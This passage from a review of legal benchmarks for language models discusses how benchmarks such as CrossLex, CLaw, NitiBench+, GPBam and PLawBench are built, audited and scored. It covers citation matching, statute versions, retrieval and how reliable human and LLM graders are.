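In stage 4, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro answered every question without seeing the proposed answer and named the legal authorities they relied on. A question passed only if all three gave the same answer and their citations were consistent with the authorities recorded in stage 1. The team rejected the other questions or sent them back to be rewritten.

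In the fifth stage, two people with formal legal training independently reviewed every question that had passed the earlier stages. They checked the answer, the citations, the wrong options and whether the rule matched the country, and decided what to do with borderline cases. Disagreements were settled by adjudication based on the official legal sources. Revised questions went through validation again.

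In stage 6, assembly, the team removed duplicates and divided the remaining 6,149 items into training (70%), validation (10%) and test (20%) sets. All the questions from one fact group went into the same set.

The last precaution is weaker than it looks because the seven fact groups of each issue share the same rules and mostly the same result, and the team split them across the three sets. A model trained on five of the groups has already seen the provisions it needs for the other two. Yang and colleagues report that training small models on the CrossLex training set greatly improved their citations, while giving models retrieved legal texts helped only a little. Part of the gain from training may come from memorising the authorities for 55 issues.

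### What two reviewers can show

Yang and colleagues don't report how many reviewers took part, how often they disagreed or how many questions they rejected, which limits what readers can learn from the independent review.

The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here p₀ is the share of items on which two reviewers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each decided at random at their usual rates. Suppose each reviewer accepts 90 of 100 questions, and they agree on 90. They would agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the questions, so κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. Kappa is much lower than the raw agreement of 90% because the reviewers often disagree about which questions are bad: of the 15 questions that at least one of them rejects, both reject only 5.

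In *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (2026), a study of models on Vietnamese law, two raters independently sorted the errors in 480 model outputs into nine categories and reached a kappa of 0.72. They then settled every disagreement in a group session that the lead researcher moderated. This is quick, but junior raters may defer to the person in charge. It is safer to have a third lawyer decide after reading both views without knowing whose they are. Both methods produce a single label, so the builders should also keep a record of the original disagreement. If two qualified lawyers still differ after rereading the statute, the item may have two defensible answers.

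Blind review takes less time than writing the answers, but still a substantial amount. In *Legal-DC* (2026), a benchmark on answering questions from legal documents, annotators proofread one another's work without seeing the first round's labels. Each spent 6.2 hours on the first round and 3.8 hours on proofreading, about 60% as long.

### Grounded Joint and the results

Yang and colleagues score answers and citations together with a measure they call Grounded Joint. Each item earns its citation F1 if the answer is right and zero if the answer is wrong, and the score is the average over all N items:

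GJ = (1/N) × sum of [answer correct] × citation F1.

Suppose a model answers four questions. It gets three right, with citation F1 scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, and one wrong, with a citation F1 score of 1. Its accuracy is 75% and its average citation F1 is 62.5%, but its Grounded Joint score is (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 37.5%, because an answer scores zero if it is wrong or cites no correct authority. The recorded list of authorities must be complete for the score to be reliable, since a model loses marks for citing a valid source that is missing from the list.

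The table shows results for seven of the 17 models, in percent. The last column averages the Grounded Joint scores of the three tasks.

| Model | Single task | Combination task | Matching task | Grounded Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 43.7 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 86.9 | 52.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 99.1 | 40.5 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8 | 99.6 | 71.8 | 47.8 |
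| GLM-5.2 | 97.8 | 99.1 | 62.7 | 48.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.8 | 86.6 | 30.4 | 34.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1 | 97.0 | 27.6 | 29.3 |

The single task hardly separates the best models. These seven models' scores are consistent with a test of 77 questions per jurisdiction. If that is the number, GPT-5.6 made one mistake in 231 answers and Gemini 3.1 Pro made none. Their citations on the same task were much worse, with an F1 of 60.0% for GPT-5.6 and 46.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

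The matching scores are hard to reconcile with how the team built the benchmark. Every matching question had to pass a check in which GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed on the answer. If anything, this check should favour models from the same three families. But newer models from those families got most of the matching questions wrong, while Claude Opus 4.8, whose family had no part in the check, got 86.9% right.

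Yang and colleagues attribute the low scores to a "binding gap", meaning that models find the right conclusions but attach them to the wrong legal system. This explanation doesn't fit GPT-5.6 well. It got all three assignments right on 43.7% of questions, and its scores on the individual assignments were only slightly higher, at 47.6% for the Chinese, 46.6% for the Californian and 50.7% for the German. If these figures cover the same questions, GPT-5.6 got all three assignments wrong on at least 42% of them, whereas a model that only confused two countries would still get the third right. Llama 3.3, released in 2024, did far better than GPT-5.6 on the Californian assignments (77.8%) and the German ones (66.0%). GPT-5.6 also scored 98.1% on the combination task, which requires linking each result to a country too.

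Failures on whole questions look more like a technical problem, such as answers in a format that the scorer couldn't read. They may also come from luck in the filter. If a model's output varies from run to run, and the team rewrites rejected questions until one version passes, some questions will pass by chance and fail the next time. The paper does not discuss the contradiction. Running the three validators on the final test set, with the test prompt, would probably resolve it. Until someone does this, the matching scores are weak evidence about legal reasoning.

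### What agreement between models filters out

Keeping only the questions on which models agree can make a benchmark too easy. Suppose a builder has 1,000 candidate questions, 700 easy and 300 hard. Three validator models each answer 98% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones correctly, with independent errors. All three are right on 0.98³ = 94% of the easy questions and 0.6³ = 22% of the hard ones, so about 659 easy questions and 65 hard ones remain. The share of hard questions falls from 30% to 9%. A fourth model of the same ability would score 86.6% on the original questions and 94.6% on the remaining ones.

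Such a filter would produce near-perfect scores like those on CrossLex's single task, but the questions could also have been easy from the start. The number of candidates that failed at each stage, broken down by issue, would help to tell these explanations apart.

Models' mistakes are not independent, so a filter can also let wrong answers through. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, flagged every question on which at least half the models chose the same answer and that answer differed from the key. GPT-5.4 then checked 998 of these questions against authoritative sources. The key was right in 65.4% and wrong in 23.8%. The remaining questions were unclear, or neither the key nor the models had the correct answer. So when at least half the models agreed on an answer that contradicted the key, they were usually wrong.

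Law may be more exposed to this than cybersecurity. Models that learned an older version of a statute can agree on a rule that no longer applies. Models also tend to side with the majority on open questions. In a Thai bar-exam study that Nagl describes, three examiners disagreed about how to grade an answer on a point the regulations didn't cover. Of 26 LLM judges, 22 gave scores that matched or came close to the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority's, although it was defensible.

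Disagreement between models is more useful for choosing which questions people should review. The statistics researchers, for example, checked the questions that the models missed against the exam papers, corrected two answer keys and kept the hard questions.

### Published audits of legal benchmarks

Official exam keys seem to lack audits, but researchers have audited parts of some legal benchmarks. In *From Query to Counsel*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked the reference answers for LawBench's consultation task, which has 500 questions from a Chinese legal-advice website. They used a language model to flag possible errors and suggest corrections, which legal professionals then reviewed line by line. They found legal or factual errors in 340 of the 500 answers (68%). One answer claimed that every flat owner must sign a service contract, when the owners' committee can sign for all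 of them. Another discussed a payment default unrelated to the question. LawBench marks this task by word overlap with the reference, so models earned points for resembling the flawed answers.

The 68% figure warrants some caution because it includes incomplete answers. Several of the published examples missed the point of a question or left out a statute, so a count of answers that state the law wrongly would be lower. The auditors also belonged to the research team, so they were not neutral. They used language models to write the corrected answers and then tested their own system on the corrected set, where it came first on most measures.

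In one example of this risk, a parent who drove drunk in early 2011, before this became a crime, asks whether the offence affects a child's application to an aviation school. The audit found that the original answer ignored aviation background checks, among other faults. Lu and colleagues' system replied that the offence would not affect the application, and its printed answer cites only criminal law. They still call this answer the most accurate of the three they compare.

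*PoliLegalLM* (2026), a report on a Chinese legal model, describes two faults in a different LawBench task, in which models recite a given article. Some reference texts never matched the question, and others, collected before September 2023, had since gone out of date. The team deleted items with clear errors, which left 462, while LawBench's other tasks have 500. It then added "as of September 2023" to the remaining prompts, a simple fix that keeps old items usable.

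The third audit covers a 200-question legal set in *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred model. The team took the questions that at least one strong model had missed and showed them, with the official answers, to Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It removed 11 questions (5.5%). About half had a wrong official answer, and in the rest the question itself was faulty. This method can't find a wrong official answer that every strong model also gave, because the team checked only questions that a model had missed.

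Errors also spread from one benchmark to another. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces some wrong labels in general benchmarks to older datasets that later builders copied unchanged. The same could happen in Chinese legal benchmarks, because LawBench, LAiW and LexEval all reuse questions from JEC-QA. A wrong answer in JEC-QA's key could lower a model's score on all three. The audit estimated the quality of each label from the pattern of right and wrong answers across many models. Of the items it flagged, 81% had a wrong or subjective label, compared with 3% of the others. The method needs only the models' answers, so it would be easy to try on legal benchmarks.

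### Combining the checks

Each item should state the date on which the law applies, and the builder should store the provisions behind the answer in the version in force on that date. When the legislature amends a provision, a program can then list the affected items. For items from judgments, the builder should also check whether the judgment was appealed and compare the extracted labels with the original text.

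Next, a second lawyer should answer the question from the facts, without seeing the reference answer. If that is too expensive for the whole set, a random tenth of the questions is enough to estimate how often lawyers differ. A third lawyer then compares the two answers with the statute and settles on one corrected answer, accepts both, or sends the question back for rewriting because its facts are ambiguous.

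Models can then help find errors that the lawyers missed. The models should answer without seeing the reference answers, and lawyers should review every question on which several strong models contradict the reference. The builder should change or remove an item only when a lawyer finds a legal reason to, so that hard questions stay in the set.

This search covers only items where models disagree with the key, so it can't measure the overall error rate. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected test of reading long documents, acknowledges the same limit, since its check covered only questions that one system had answered confidently and been marked wrong on. Checking a random sample avoids this problem. If lawyers check n randomly chosen items and find no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The professors who audited PLawBench checked 170 items. If they had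 found no errors, the upper limit would be about 1.8%, but Shi and colleagues report only that the results were positive.

Reviewers need to be tested too, especially when they check drafts from a model. The benchmark's builder can plant, say, 20 wrong answers among the real ones. If the reviewers catch only 12, they have probably missed about 40% of the real errors as well.

The builder should then publish how many items failed at each stage, how often the reviewers agreed, and a log of every later correction and the reason for it. The MMLongBench team released such a log with the original file so others could compare the two. The team also listed about 95 entries where a capable system disagreed with the answer key but the team couldn't prove the key wrong. It left those answers unchanged.

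## Testing whether models know and cite the statutes

Codified law gives benchmark builders an official text to check a model's answers against. But knowing a statute involves several abilities, and a model can have one without the others. The scooter case illustrates four of them.

| Ability | In the scooter case | Usual test |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting | Write out Article 1165(1) from memory | Compare the output with the official text |
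| Choosing | See that the general fault rule governs and the motor-vehicle rules don't | Compare the chosen provisions with a reference list |
| Citing | Give the right statute, article and paragraph, in the version that applies | Check the number and the version |
| Using | Apply the text of Article 1165(1) to Chen's phone and Zhao's mirror | Supply the text and grade the analysis |

Most benchmarks test several of these skills at once, which makes failures hard to diagnose. For example, all 24 models on PLawBench scored much lower on statutes than on facts, but a model that omits an article may never have learned it, or may have learned it but failed to recognize that it was relevant.

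### Citation F1 and matching rules

The usual score for citations is citation F1. It combines precision (the share of cited provisions that are right) with recall (the share of the reference provisions that the answer cites):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose Zhao's scooter stuck out into the cycle lane, and the reference answer lists four provisions of the Civil Code: Articles 179(1), 1165(1), 1173 and 1184. A model cites five: Articles 120, 1165(2), 1173, 1184 and 1208. If the scorer compares only article numbers, three citations count as correct. Precision is 3/5, recall is 3/4, and F1 is 2 × 0.6 × 0.75 / 1.35 = 0.67.

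The result depends on what counts as a match.

| Matching rule | Right citations | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same article | 3 | 0.67 |
| Same article and paragraph | 2 | 0.44 |
| Same article, with Article 120 accepted in place of Article 179 | 4 | 0.89 |

Matching by paragraph catches a real mistake here. Article 1165(2) covers cases in which the law presumes fault, so citing it would wrongly require Chen to prove that he was careful. But paragraph matching can also be too strict, because an answer that cites "Article 1165" and explains the ordinary fault rule correctly would lose the mark too.

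Article 120 of China's Civil Code entitles an injured person to demand that the wrongdoer bear liability, and Article 179 lists the forms liability can take, including compensation. A judge could reasonably cite either in support of an order to pay compensation. If the reference answer lists only Article 179 and a model cites Article 120 instead, the scorer counts both a wrong citation and a missing one, although the answer contains no legal error. Listing accepted alternatives for each reference provision fixes this, but a lawyer has to think of them in advance.

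Builders can also leave marginal provisions out of the count. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) ignores those that Thai courts mentioned only as background. Its results suggest that many citations counted as wrong are harmless. When they could search the statutes, all 13 proprietary models cited most of the court's provisions (recall of 0.69 to 0.88) but added many others (precision of 0.36 to 0.61). In answers that cited all of the court's provisions and an even larger number of extra ones, 78% of the extra ones came from the same statute as one of the court's. Those answers still scored above the model's average for overall quality.

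A program also has to find the citations before it can compare them. German federal statutes mostly number their provisions with the sign §, while the constitution and Bavarian statutes use "Art.", short for article. Zubaer and colleagues found that a widely used extraction tool recognizes only the § form. The tool found about 21 provisions per model solution, while the solutions cite 52 on average. Any score based on it would miss citations to the constitution in a public-law exam.

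### Reciting provisions from memory

Recitation is the easiest of the four abilities to test because the official text is the only right answer. *CLaw* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed test for Chinese law. Its corpus contains all 306 national statutes, split into articles, paragraphs and subparagraphs. Including earlier versions of the statutes, it has 424 versions and 64,849 entries.

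One task gives the model the text of a provision and asks for its number, and the other does the reverse. On the first task, the best of ten models, Doubao 1.5 Pro, named the right article 58.8% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 56.1% and 55.8%, but fourth-placed Qwen2.5-Max scored 24.1%. When models also had to name the right paragraph, average accuracy fell to about a third of the article-level figure. All the models date from early 2025 or before.

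Xu and colleagues report that leading models, including o1, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, frequently cited repealed or invented provisions. DeepSeek-R1 made several kinds of error in their examples. When asked for Article 48 of the law on exit and entry, which lets foreign permanent residents live and work in China on their residence permit, it made up a rule about travellers stranded by natural disasters or equipment failure. It gave the right text for an article of the Advertising Law but added penalties from another article. It also declined to recite some recent statutes because they might postdate its training data. Counting a refusal as an error makes sense in a recall test, but a lawyer would much prefer a refusal to an invented rule.

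Web search did not reliably help. Xu and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1, with search turned on, for the August 2014 version of Article 82 of the Securities Law, which banned using misappropriated public funds to trade securities. The model found a page from 1998 and identified its date, but still returned the old Article 82, on takeover bids, which had since become Article 89.

The dates in CLaw's questions are ambiguous. China's legislature amended the Administrative Litigation Law on 27 June 2017, and the amendment took effect on 1 July. Xu and colleagues ask for the law "of" 27 June 2017. In analysing one answer, they take this to mean the older version, which was still in force that day. In analysing another, they accept as correct a fourth paragraph of Article 25, which the 2017 amendment added. A model could therefore lose marks for choosing the version that a court would have applied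 on the date in the question.

CLaw also includes 254 of the Supreme People's Court's guiding cases. The model receives the facts, the courts' decisions and a question about the main dispute, and an LLM judge compares its answer with the court's reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest (84.8 out of 100) and o1 lowest (54.9). Because the prompt includes the outcome, the task tests whether a model can justify a result more than whether it can reach one. For example, one question is whether "all risks" insurance covers cargo lost through a dispute over a ship's hire, but the prompt already includes the Supreme People's Court's decision to restore the judgment ordering the insurer to pay.

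Models that recalled the statutes better tended to reason better about the cases. Reasoning scores had a correlation of 0.61 with article accuracy and 0.70 with paragraph accuracy. These figures are very imprecise because only ten models were tested, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.61 correlation runs from about zero to 0.90. Doubao was the best at naming articles but ranked seventh in reasoning.

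### Amendments that never happened

Statutes change, and a model's training data usually contains more text about an old rule than about its replacement. One way to test whether a model can adapt is to invent an amendment, which the model can't have learned in training.

In *LeKUBE*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2024) paid law students to write fictional amendments to China's Criminal Law and Civil Code. For each amendment, the students also wrote a multiple-choice question whose right answer changes with the law. For example, suppose an amended Article 1173 of the Civil Code denied any compensation to a careless victim. If the victim's scooter stuck out into the cycle lane, the right answer would change from "reduced damages" to "no damages".

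LeKUBE mainly tests methods for updating a model, such as further training, editing its internal parameters or adding the new text to the prompt. After an update, the model has to recite the amended provision, recognise it from its text, say which details changed and answer a question about a case. Wang and colleagues also check whether the update damages the model's memory of other provisions, whether the method still works when many provisions change at once, and whether later updates erase earlier ones. They found existing methods fell well short of what legal work needs. Statutes are harder to update than ordinary facts partly because they are longer. An article of the Criminal Law averages about 136 Chinese characters, while the new facts in a standard test of model editing average under seven English characters.

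*LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests judgment prediction in a similar way. It breaks a provision into six components, including the person it covers, the act, the conditions and the sentence, and defines 31 types of change to them. No court has decided cases under the changed rules, so instead of using real judgments as answers, it compares each model's predictions before and after the change. Software engineers call this method metamorphic testing.

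Suppose the legislature limited theft to goods worth more than 5,000 yuan. A defendant who took a 2,000-yuan phone should go from guilty to not guilty, and one who took a 9,000-yuan laptop should stay guilty. Checking these predictions doesn't require knowing the exact sentence a court would impose.

The five models were reliable when the outcome should stay the same but struggled when it should change. Han and colleagues found that language models adapted better only to changes in the sentence. All the models did worse when the change was reworded than when it was explicit, which suggests that they relied partly on keywords. A model that ignored every amendment would pass all the tests in which the outcome stays the same, so a single pass rate for both kinds of test would hide the failure. Chen and colleagues attribute the failures to models falling back on legal concepts from their training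 data.

### Amendments that did happen

Invented amendments isolate a model's ability to adapt, but in real cases it also matters which version of the law the court applied. Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts and found that 50.7% cite law that has since changed, rising to 67.1% for the Supreme Court. They also checked 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions. In 44 of them, the reference answers cite statutes at least in part, but only nine record which version. They say that none grades a model on the version, but this overlooks CLaw, which compares the text a model recites with a dated version of the law.

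The NitiBench+ benchmark consists of 1,670 cases from three Thai courts. Language models picked the decisions and extracted the facts, questions, rulings and citations, and people checked every item against the original. For each cited provision, the benchmark stores the text in force on the day of the decision and the current text.

In one case, an insured woman died in Thailand without a spouse, children, parents or named beneficiary, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the Social Security Fund. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2014 because the provision did not list siblings as heirs. A 2015 amendment added them, so a model that correctly applies today's text will get the case wrong by allowing the claim.

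The team gave 13 open-weight models the right provisions for each case, once in the old version and once in the current one. Three LLM judges graded the answers from 0 to 10 using the Thai Bar Council's marking scheme, which caps an answer with the wrong result at 4. The table shows how much higher the models scored with the old text.

| Cases | Number | Gain from the text in force at the time |
|---|---|---|
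| Law unchanged | 487 | 0.01 |
| Law amended, only the wording differs | 331 | 0.00 |
| Law amended, the relevant rule differs | 428 | 0.45 |
| Law repealed | 424 | 0.79 |

This comparison is well controlled because the cases and citations stay the same and only the version changes. Scores on the unchanged cases, which serve as a check, hardly moved.

Citation F1 barely detects the problem when models receive the current text of a statute instead of the old one. In the cases where the rule differed, it fell by only 0.04, because the models still cited the right section numbers. The share of answers that agreed with the court also fell only slightly on amended law, from 59.2% with the old text to 57.6% with the current one. Most of the loss was in the quality of the reasoning. The strongest models lost the most, up to 1.35 points on repealed law, probably because they rely more on the text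 they receive.

NitiBench+ simplifies by treating the law in force on the day of the decision as the right law. Courts often apply the law in force when the events took place, as Chinese courts generally do for accidents that predate the Civil Code. Some of the Thai decisions also rest on provisions that had lapsed by the time of the ruling. When models search the statutes, the software filters the results by date, so the search tests don't measure whether a model can work out which version applies.

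### From memory, with search, or with the text supplied

A closed-book test, in which a model has no access to statutes, measures knowledge of the law and the ability to apply it together. Comparing a model's closed-book score with its scores when it can search and when it is given the right provisions helps to separate the two. Akarajaradwong and colleagues made this comparison for 33 models on 500 unpublished cases. The table shows some of the models' scores out of 10, as of 13 November 2026.

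| Model | From memory | With search | Court's provisions supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.40 | 7.78 | 8.04 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 6.64 | 7.68 | 7.62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.90 | 7.28 | 7.69 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.79 | 6.39 | 6.38 |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal | 2.91 | 5.43 | 6.48 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.66 | 4.57 | 5.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.17 | 0.96 | 2.57 |

Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher from memory than any open-weight model did with search. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash recalled far less Thai law but made up much of the difference by searching about 18 times per case. Qwen3-8B never used the search tool. Finding the law is no longer the main difficulty for the top models, since giving the three leaders in the table the right provisions raises their scores by at most 0.41 points over search.

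The scores from memory also show that legal training doesn't necessarily teach a model the law. GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal, a version of GLM 5.3 Flash with extra training on legal text, scored 0.17 points lower than the original from memory. With search it scored 0.63 points higher, partly because it searched more.

Invented citations were one of CLaw's main findings, but the best models now almost never produce them. Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked every provision that models cited from memory against the Thai statute book. Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 provisions it cited and Gemini 4 Argon invented one of 3,692, while the small Nemotron 3 Nano Omni invented 53%. About four in five of the invented citations named a statute that doesn't exist. The check only tests whether a provision exists, so a real provision passes even if it is irrelevant or outdated.

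Most models ran only once per case, so small differences in the table mean little. The three judge models come from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, whose models lead the ranking.

### Full opinions without statutes

The Thai court cases in NitiBench+ average five or six citations each, but German exam solutions need many more. Zubaer and colleagues tested this harder task with GPBam, their set of 81 public-law cases from the University of Passau. The facts average 924 words and cite about four provisions, while the reference solutions average 7,080 words and cite 52 provisions from about 12 statutes. A model therefore has to identify nearly all the relevant law itself.

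The main task is to write a complete Gutachten with a table of contents. Three open-weight models, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.6-35B and DeepSeek V4 Flash, each compare the Gutachten with the reference solution and give it a mark from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Its score is the middle of the three marks multiplied by 100, and a tested model's score is its average over the 81 cases. To test the scale, the team submitted the reference solutions themselves, which scored 100, and reference solutions to the wrong case, which scored 0.

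The 32 models scored from 4.81 (Llama 3.1 8B) to 76.42 (Claude Opus 5), with a median of 30.2. Gemini 3.7 Flash came second with 67.10, and DeepSeek V4 Flash third with 43.77. Claude Opus 5 ran inside an agent program that added its own instructions, which may explain part of its lead. The 32 models did not include any Claude Fable, GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models.

The three judges ranked the models almost identically, but no human graded the essays. Claude Opus 5 re-marked 21 of them and broadly agreed on the order, but it was harsher on the better essays. It penalised invented provisions and reversed results more than the judges did, so the top scores may be too generous.

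The essays cite far too few provisions, 14.5 on average. Of these, 56% are also in the reference solution, but they cover only 16% of the solution's provisions. Zubaer and colleagues measure the overlap by dividing the number of shared provisions by the number that appear in either text. An essay that cited 14 provisions, all of them in a solution with 52, would therefore have an overlap of only 27%. The measure compares only the statute and section number. The prompt also tells models to cite the paragraph and sentence, but these affect the score only through the judges.

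### Does reciting the law make an essay better?

In a separate task, the models had to reproduce 200 provisions word for word. Half are the provisions cited most often in the Passau solutions, and half are those German courts cite most often. Scoring by ROUGE-L, which measures shared word sequences, makes more sense here than for legal advice because the models have to reproduce the exact wording.

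Models that recited the exam provisions better also tended to write better essays, with a rank correlation of 0.92 (1 would mean identical rankings). The correlation was 0.81 when recitation was tested on the provisions that courts cite most.

The correlation between statute recitation and essay scores doesn't show that memorising statutes improves essays, because stronger models tend to be better at most things, including recitation and writing. Essay scores had a correlation of 0.85 with a general index of model ability. After controlling for that index, the correlation between recitation and essay scores was still 0.75, so general ability doesn't seem to explain all of it. But the index is a rough control, because eleven of its 29 values are estimates and it doesn't measure how much German legal text a model was trained on.

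That last factor could explain much of the remaining link. A model trained on many German judgments and textbooks would see the statutes quoted often and would also learn how lawyers apply them, so it would both recite better and write better essays. The two scores also overlap by design, because the judges check citations and the recitation task uses the provisions that the solutions cite most. The link does not hold between the top two models. Gemini 3.7 Flash recited the exam provisions slightly better than Claude Opus 5 (74.9 to 74.5), but its essays scored nine points lower.

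A better test would train a model to recite the provisions, change nothing else, and compare its essays from before and after the training. Zubaer and colleagues instead put the statutes in the prompt, which is easier.

### What supplying the statutes achieved

For seven of the models, the team built a search system over 113,362 provisions of federal and Bavarian law. A language model first turns each case into three to five legal questions. The system then searches for provisions by meaning and by keywords, merges the results and adds the best 10 or 50 passages to the prompt. The team compared eight versions of this system. In a ninth condition, called the oracle, the prompt contains the provisions cited in the reference solution, limited to the 91% that the collection includes.

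| Model | No statutes | Best of the eight search versions | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 43.8 | 47.9 | 47.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32.9 | 36.3 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 30.6 | 32.7 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 30.6 | 33.1 | 35.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 29.8 | 32.4 | 35.6 |
| Magistral Small | 23.3 | 22.8 | 25.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 22.0 | 22.9 | 25.2 |

Search raised scores by at most 4.1 points, and three of the seven models didn't improve significantly with any version. The table overstates the benefit of search because it reports the best of eight attempts for each model. The oracle added 2 to 6 points, and the gaps between the models remained.

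The search system found little of the relevant law. When it retrieved 10 passages, it could have found at most about a fifth of a solution's 52 provisions, and it found 3.5% to 9.6%. When it retrieved 50, the best version found 23.9%. Still, better search would not have helped these models much. Even when the prompt included the right provisions (the oracle test), no model cited more than 41.4% of the provisions in the solution.

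Statutes may be the wrong kind of text to give a model. German exam answers depend on concepts that courts and scholars have developed, such as the duty of neighbouring builders to show consideration for each other. Zubaer and colleagues found such vocabulary in only 0.39% of the statute passages in their collection, compared with 38.5% of court decisions.

In the Thai tests, by contrast, the court's provisions raised most models' scores by one to three points out of 10. The Thai questions need only a few provisions, and many of the models knew almost no Thai law. The seven models GPBam tested with retrieval are all weak or middling. In the Thai tests, the stronger open-weight models gained most from having the right version of the text, so the GPBam results may not hold for models that write good opinions.

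### Two prompts, two conditions

Zubaer and colleagues acknowledge a further weakness in the comparison between essays with and without statutes, which is that the instructions also differ. The prompt without statutes instructs the model to cite only from the considerations it has identified, and to say so if it finds none that are relevant. The prompt with statutes omits these instructions and adds that the selection is incomplete, that state law may be missing, and that the model should cite every applicable provision whether or not its text appears. It also gives the abbreviations of six Bavarian laws as examples.

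Any of these changes could affect the essays. A model that follows the word "only" strictly may cite less, which would lower the score of essays written without the statutes and make retrieval look better. The list of Bavarian laws is a hint given for only one group of essays. A gain of two points could come from the statutes, the new instructions or both.

In an extra test that reduces this concern, the team gave three models the names of the oracle's provisions without the text. Scores changed by between −0.19 and +0.56 points, compared with gains of 4.1 to 5.9 when the text was included. For these models, the text seems to account for most of the gain. The test doesn't cover the other four models, and the team changed the instructions when they added the names, so one effect could cancel the other.

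The cleanest fix is to run the retrieval prompt without any statutes and compare the resulting essays with those written with the statutes provided. This would be cheap, since the team estimates that generating the essays without retrieval for all 32 models cost about $99 at list prices, and judging them another $32.

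## Grading written case analysis

A simple program can check an article number or a multiple-choice answer, but it can't mark a legal opinion of several pages. A grader has to decide whether the opinion found the right issues, defined each element and applied it to the facts. Most benchmark builders use an LLM judge because lawyers are slow and expensive, and they justify this by showing that its marks resemble lawyers' marks. This evidence is weaker when the lawyers disagree with one another.

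### How much human graders differ

In *Jede Korrektur eine andere Note* ("A different mark with every grader"), Hufeld (2024) had 23 graders mark 15 beginner-level German law exams on the usual scale from 0 to 18, with 15 or 16 graders marking each answer. According to Nagl's review of legal grading, the graders had a model solution but no scheme for allocating points. Nagl and colleagues report that the highest and lowest marks for the same answer were 6.47 points apart on average, and that only 42% of marks were within one point of the answer's average.

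The gap between the highest and lowest mark grows with the number of graders, so two graders would usually differ by less than 6.47 points. If the marks for an answer follow a bell curve, a gap of 6.47 points among 15 or 16 graders implies a standard deviation of about 1.85 points. In that case, 41% of the marks should be within one point of the average, which is close to Hufeld's 42%. Two graders picked at random would then differ by about two points. With a pass mark of 4, about one grader in five would fail an answer whose average mark is 5.

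An exam answer therefore has no single correct score in the way that a provision has a correct number. It has an average, which a large group of graders could estimate well, and a spread around it. One grader's mark is a noisy estimate of the average. Statisticians describe the noise with a reliability r, the share of the variation in marks that comes from real differences between the answers. The average of k graders has the reliability

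r_k = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

In a 1968 study that Nagl cites, 17 American law professors marked the same essays without a scoring guide, and a single professor's reliability was 0.58. The Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.96 for the average of all 17, matching the figure in the study. In BenGER, where three reviewers from a pool of five marked each answer, reliability was 0.63 for a single reviewer and 0.84 for the average of three. Validating an LLM judge against one lawyer doesn't show whether a disagreement is the LLM's error or the lawyer's.

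Graders' marks vary less when they share a marking scheme. On a German mock exam in public law, Strecker and colleagues found a spread of 5.25 points among graders without a scheme and 2.94 among graders with one. But any mistakes in the scheme affect all the graders who use it, so closer marks aren't necessarily better.

### What a rubric changes

PLawBench, a Chinese benchmark of legal practice, has a rubric for every question, and the rubrics contain about 12,500 items in total. Shi and colleagues give an example of how a rubric can change a score, in which one answer received 76.5 of 80 points from a judge without a rubric and 49 from a judge with one.

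The question concerns a couple who divorced on paper in 2025 to qualify to buy a flat and keep a public rental home, went on living together, and then disputed a lottery prize. The answer was correct that each of them owns half of the winnings, and the judge with the rubric gave it all 10 points for the conclusion, 24 of 30 for the reasoning, 10 of 20 for the facts and 5 of 20 for the statutes. The answer left out the reason for the divorce, challenged a receipt only on the ground of fraud without considering a serious misunderstanding, and cited Article 308 of the Civil Code but not Article 303.

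Of the 31 points lost, 25 were for facts and statutes that the answer left out. A judge without a list of required points is unlikely to notice omissions in fluent text. But the lawyer who wrote the rubric decided how many points those omissions would lose, and whether 49 is the fairer mark depends on whether that decision was right. A single example also can't show how often a rubric changes a mark this much.

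PLawBench awards reasoning points under two rules. On some questions, the steps can come in any order, as with the conditions for filing a lawsuit in Article 122 of the Civil Procedure Law, none of which depends on another. On others, such as the copyright case, each step is worth 10 points, and the answer earns them only if the steps come in the prescribed order, whatever its conclusion. The second rule withholds points from answers that reach the right result without addressing a question it depends on, but it can also penalise a defensible alternative route.

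The consultation rubric rates each question the model should ask the client by importance. Asking whether a borrower personally signed the loan note is worth three points because the case depends on it, while a question about a minor detail is worth one. Suggesting that the client backdate a contract reduces the whole score to zero. In the drafting tasks, the model loses 10 points for each wrongly cited provision.

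### PLawBench's choice of judge

To choose the judge model, Shi and colleagues sampled at least 10% of the questions from each legal field and had three experts mark every answer. They then measured how closely three candidate models' marks followed the experts' marks. The table shows the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match.

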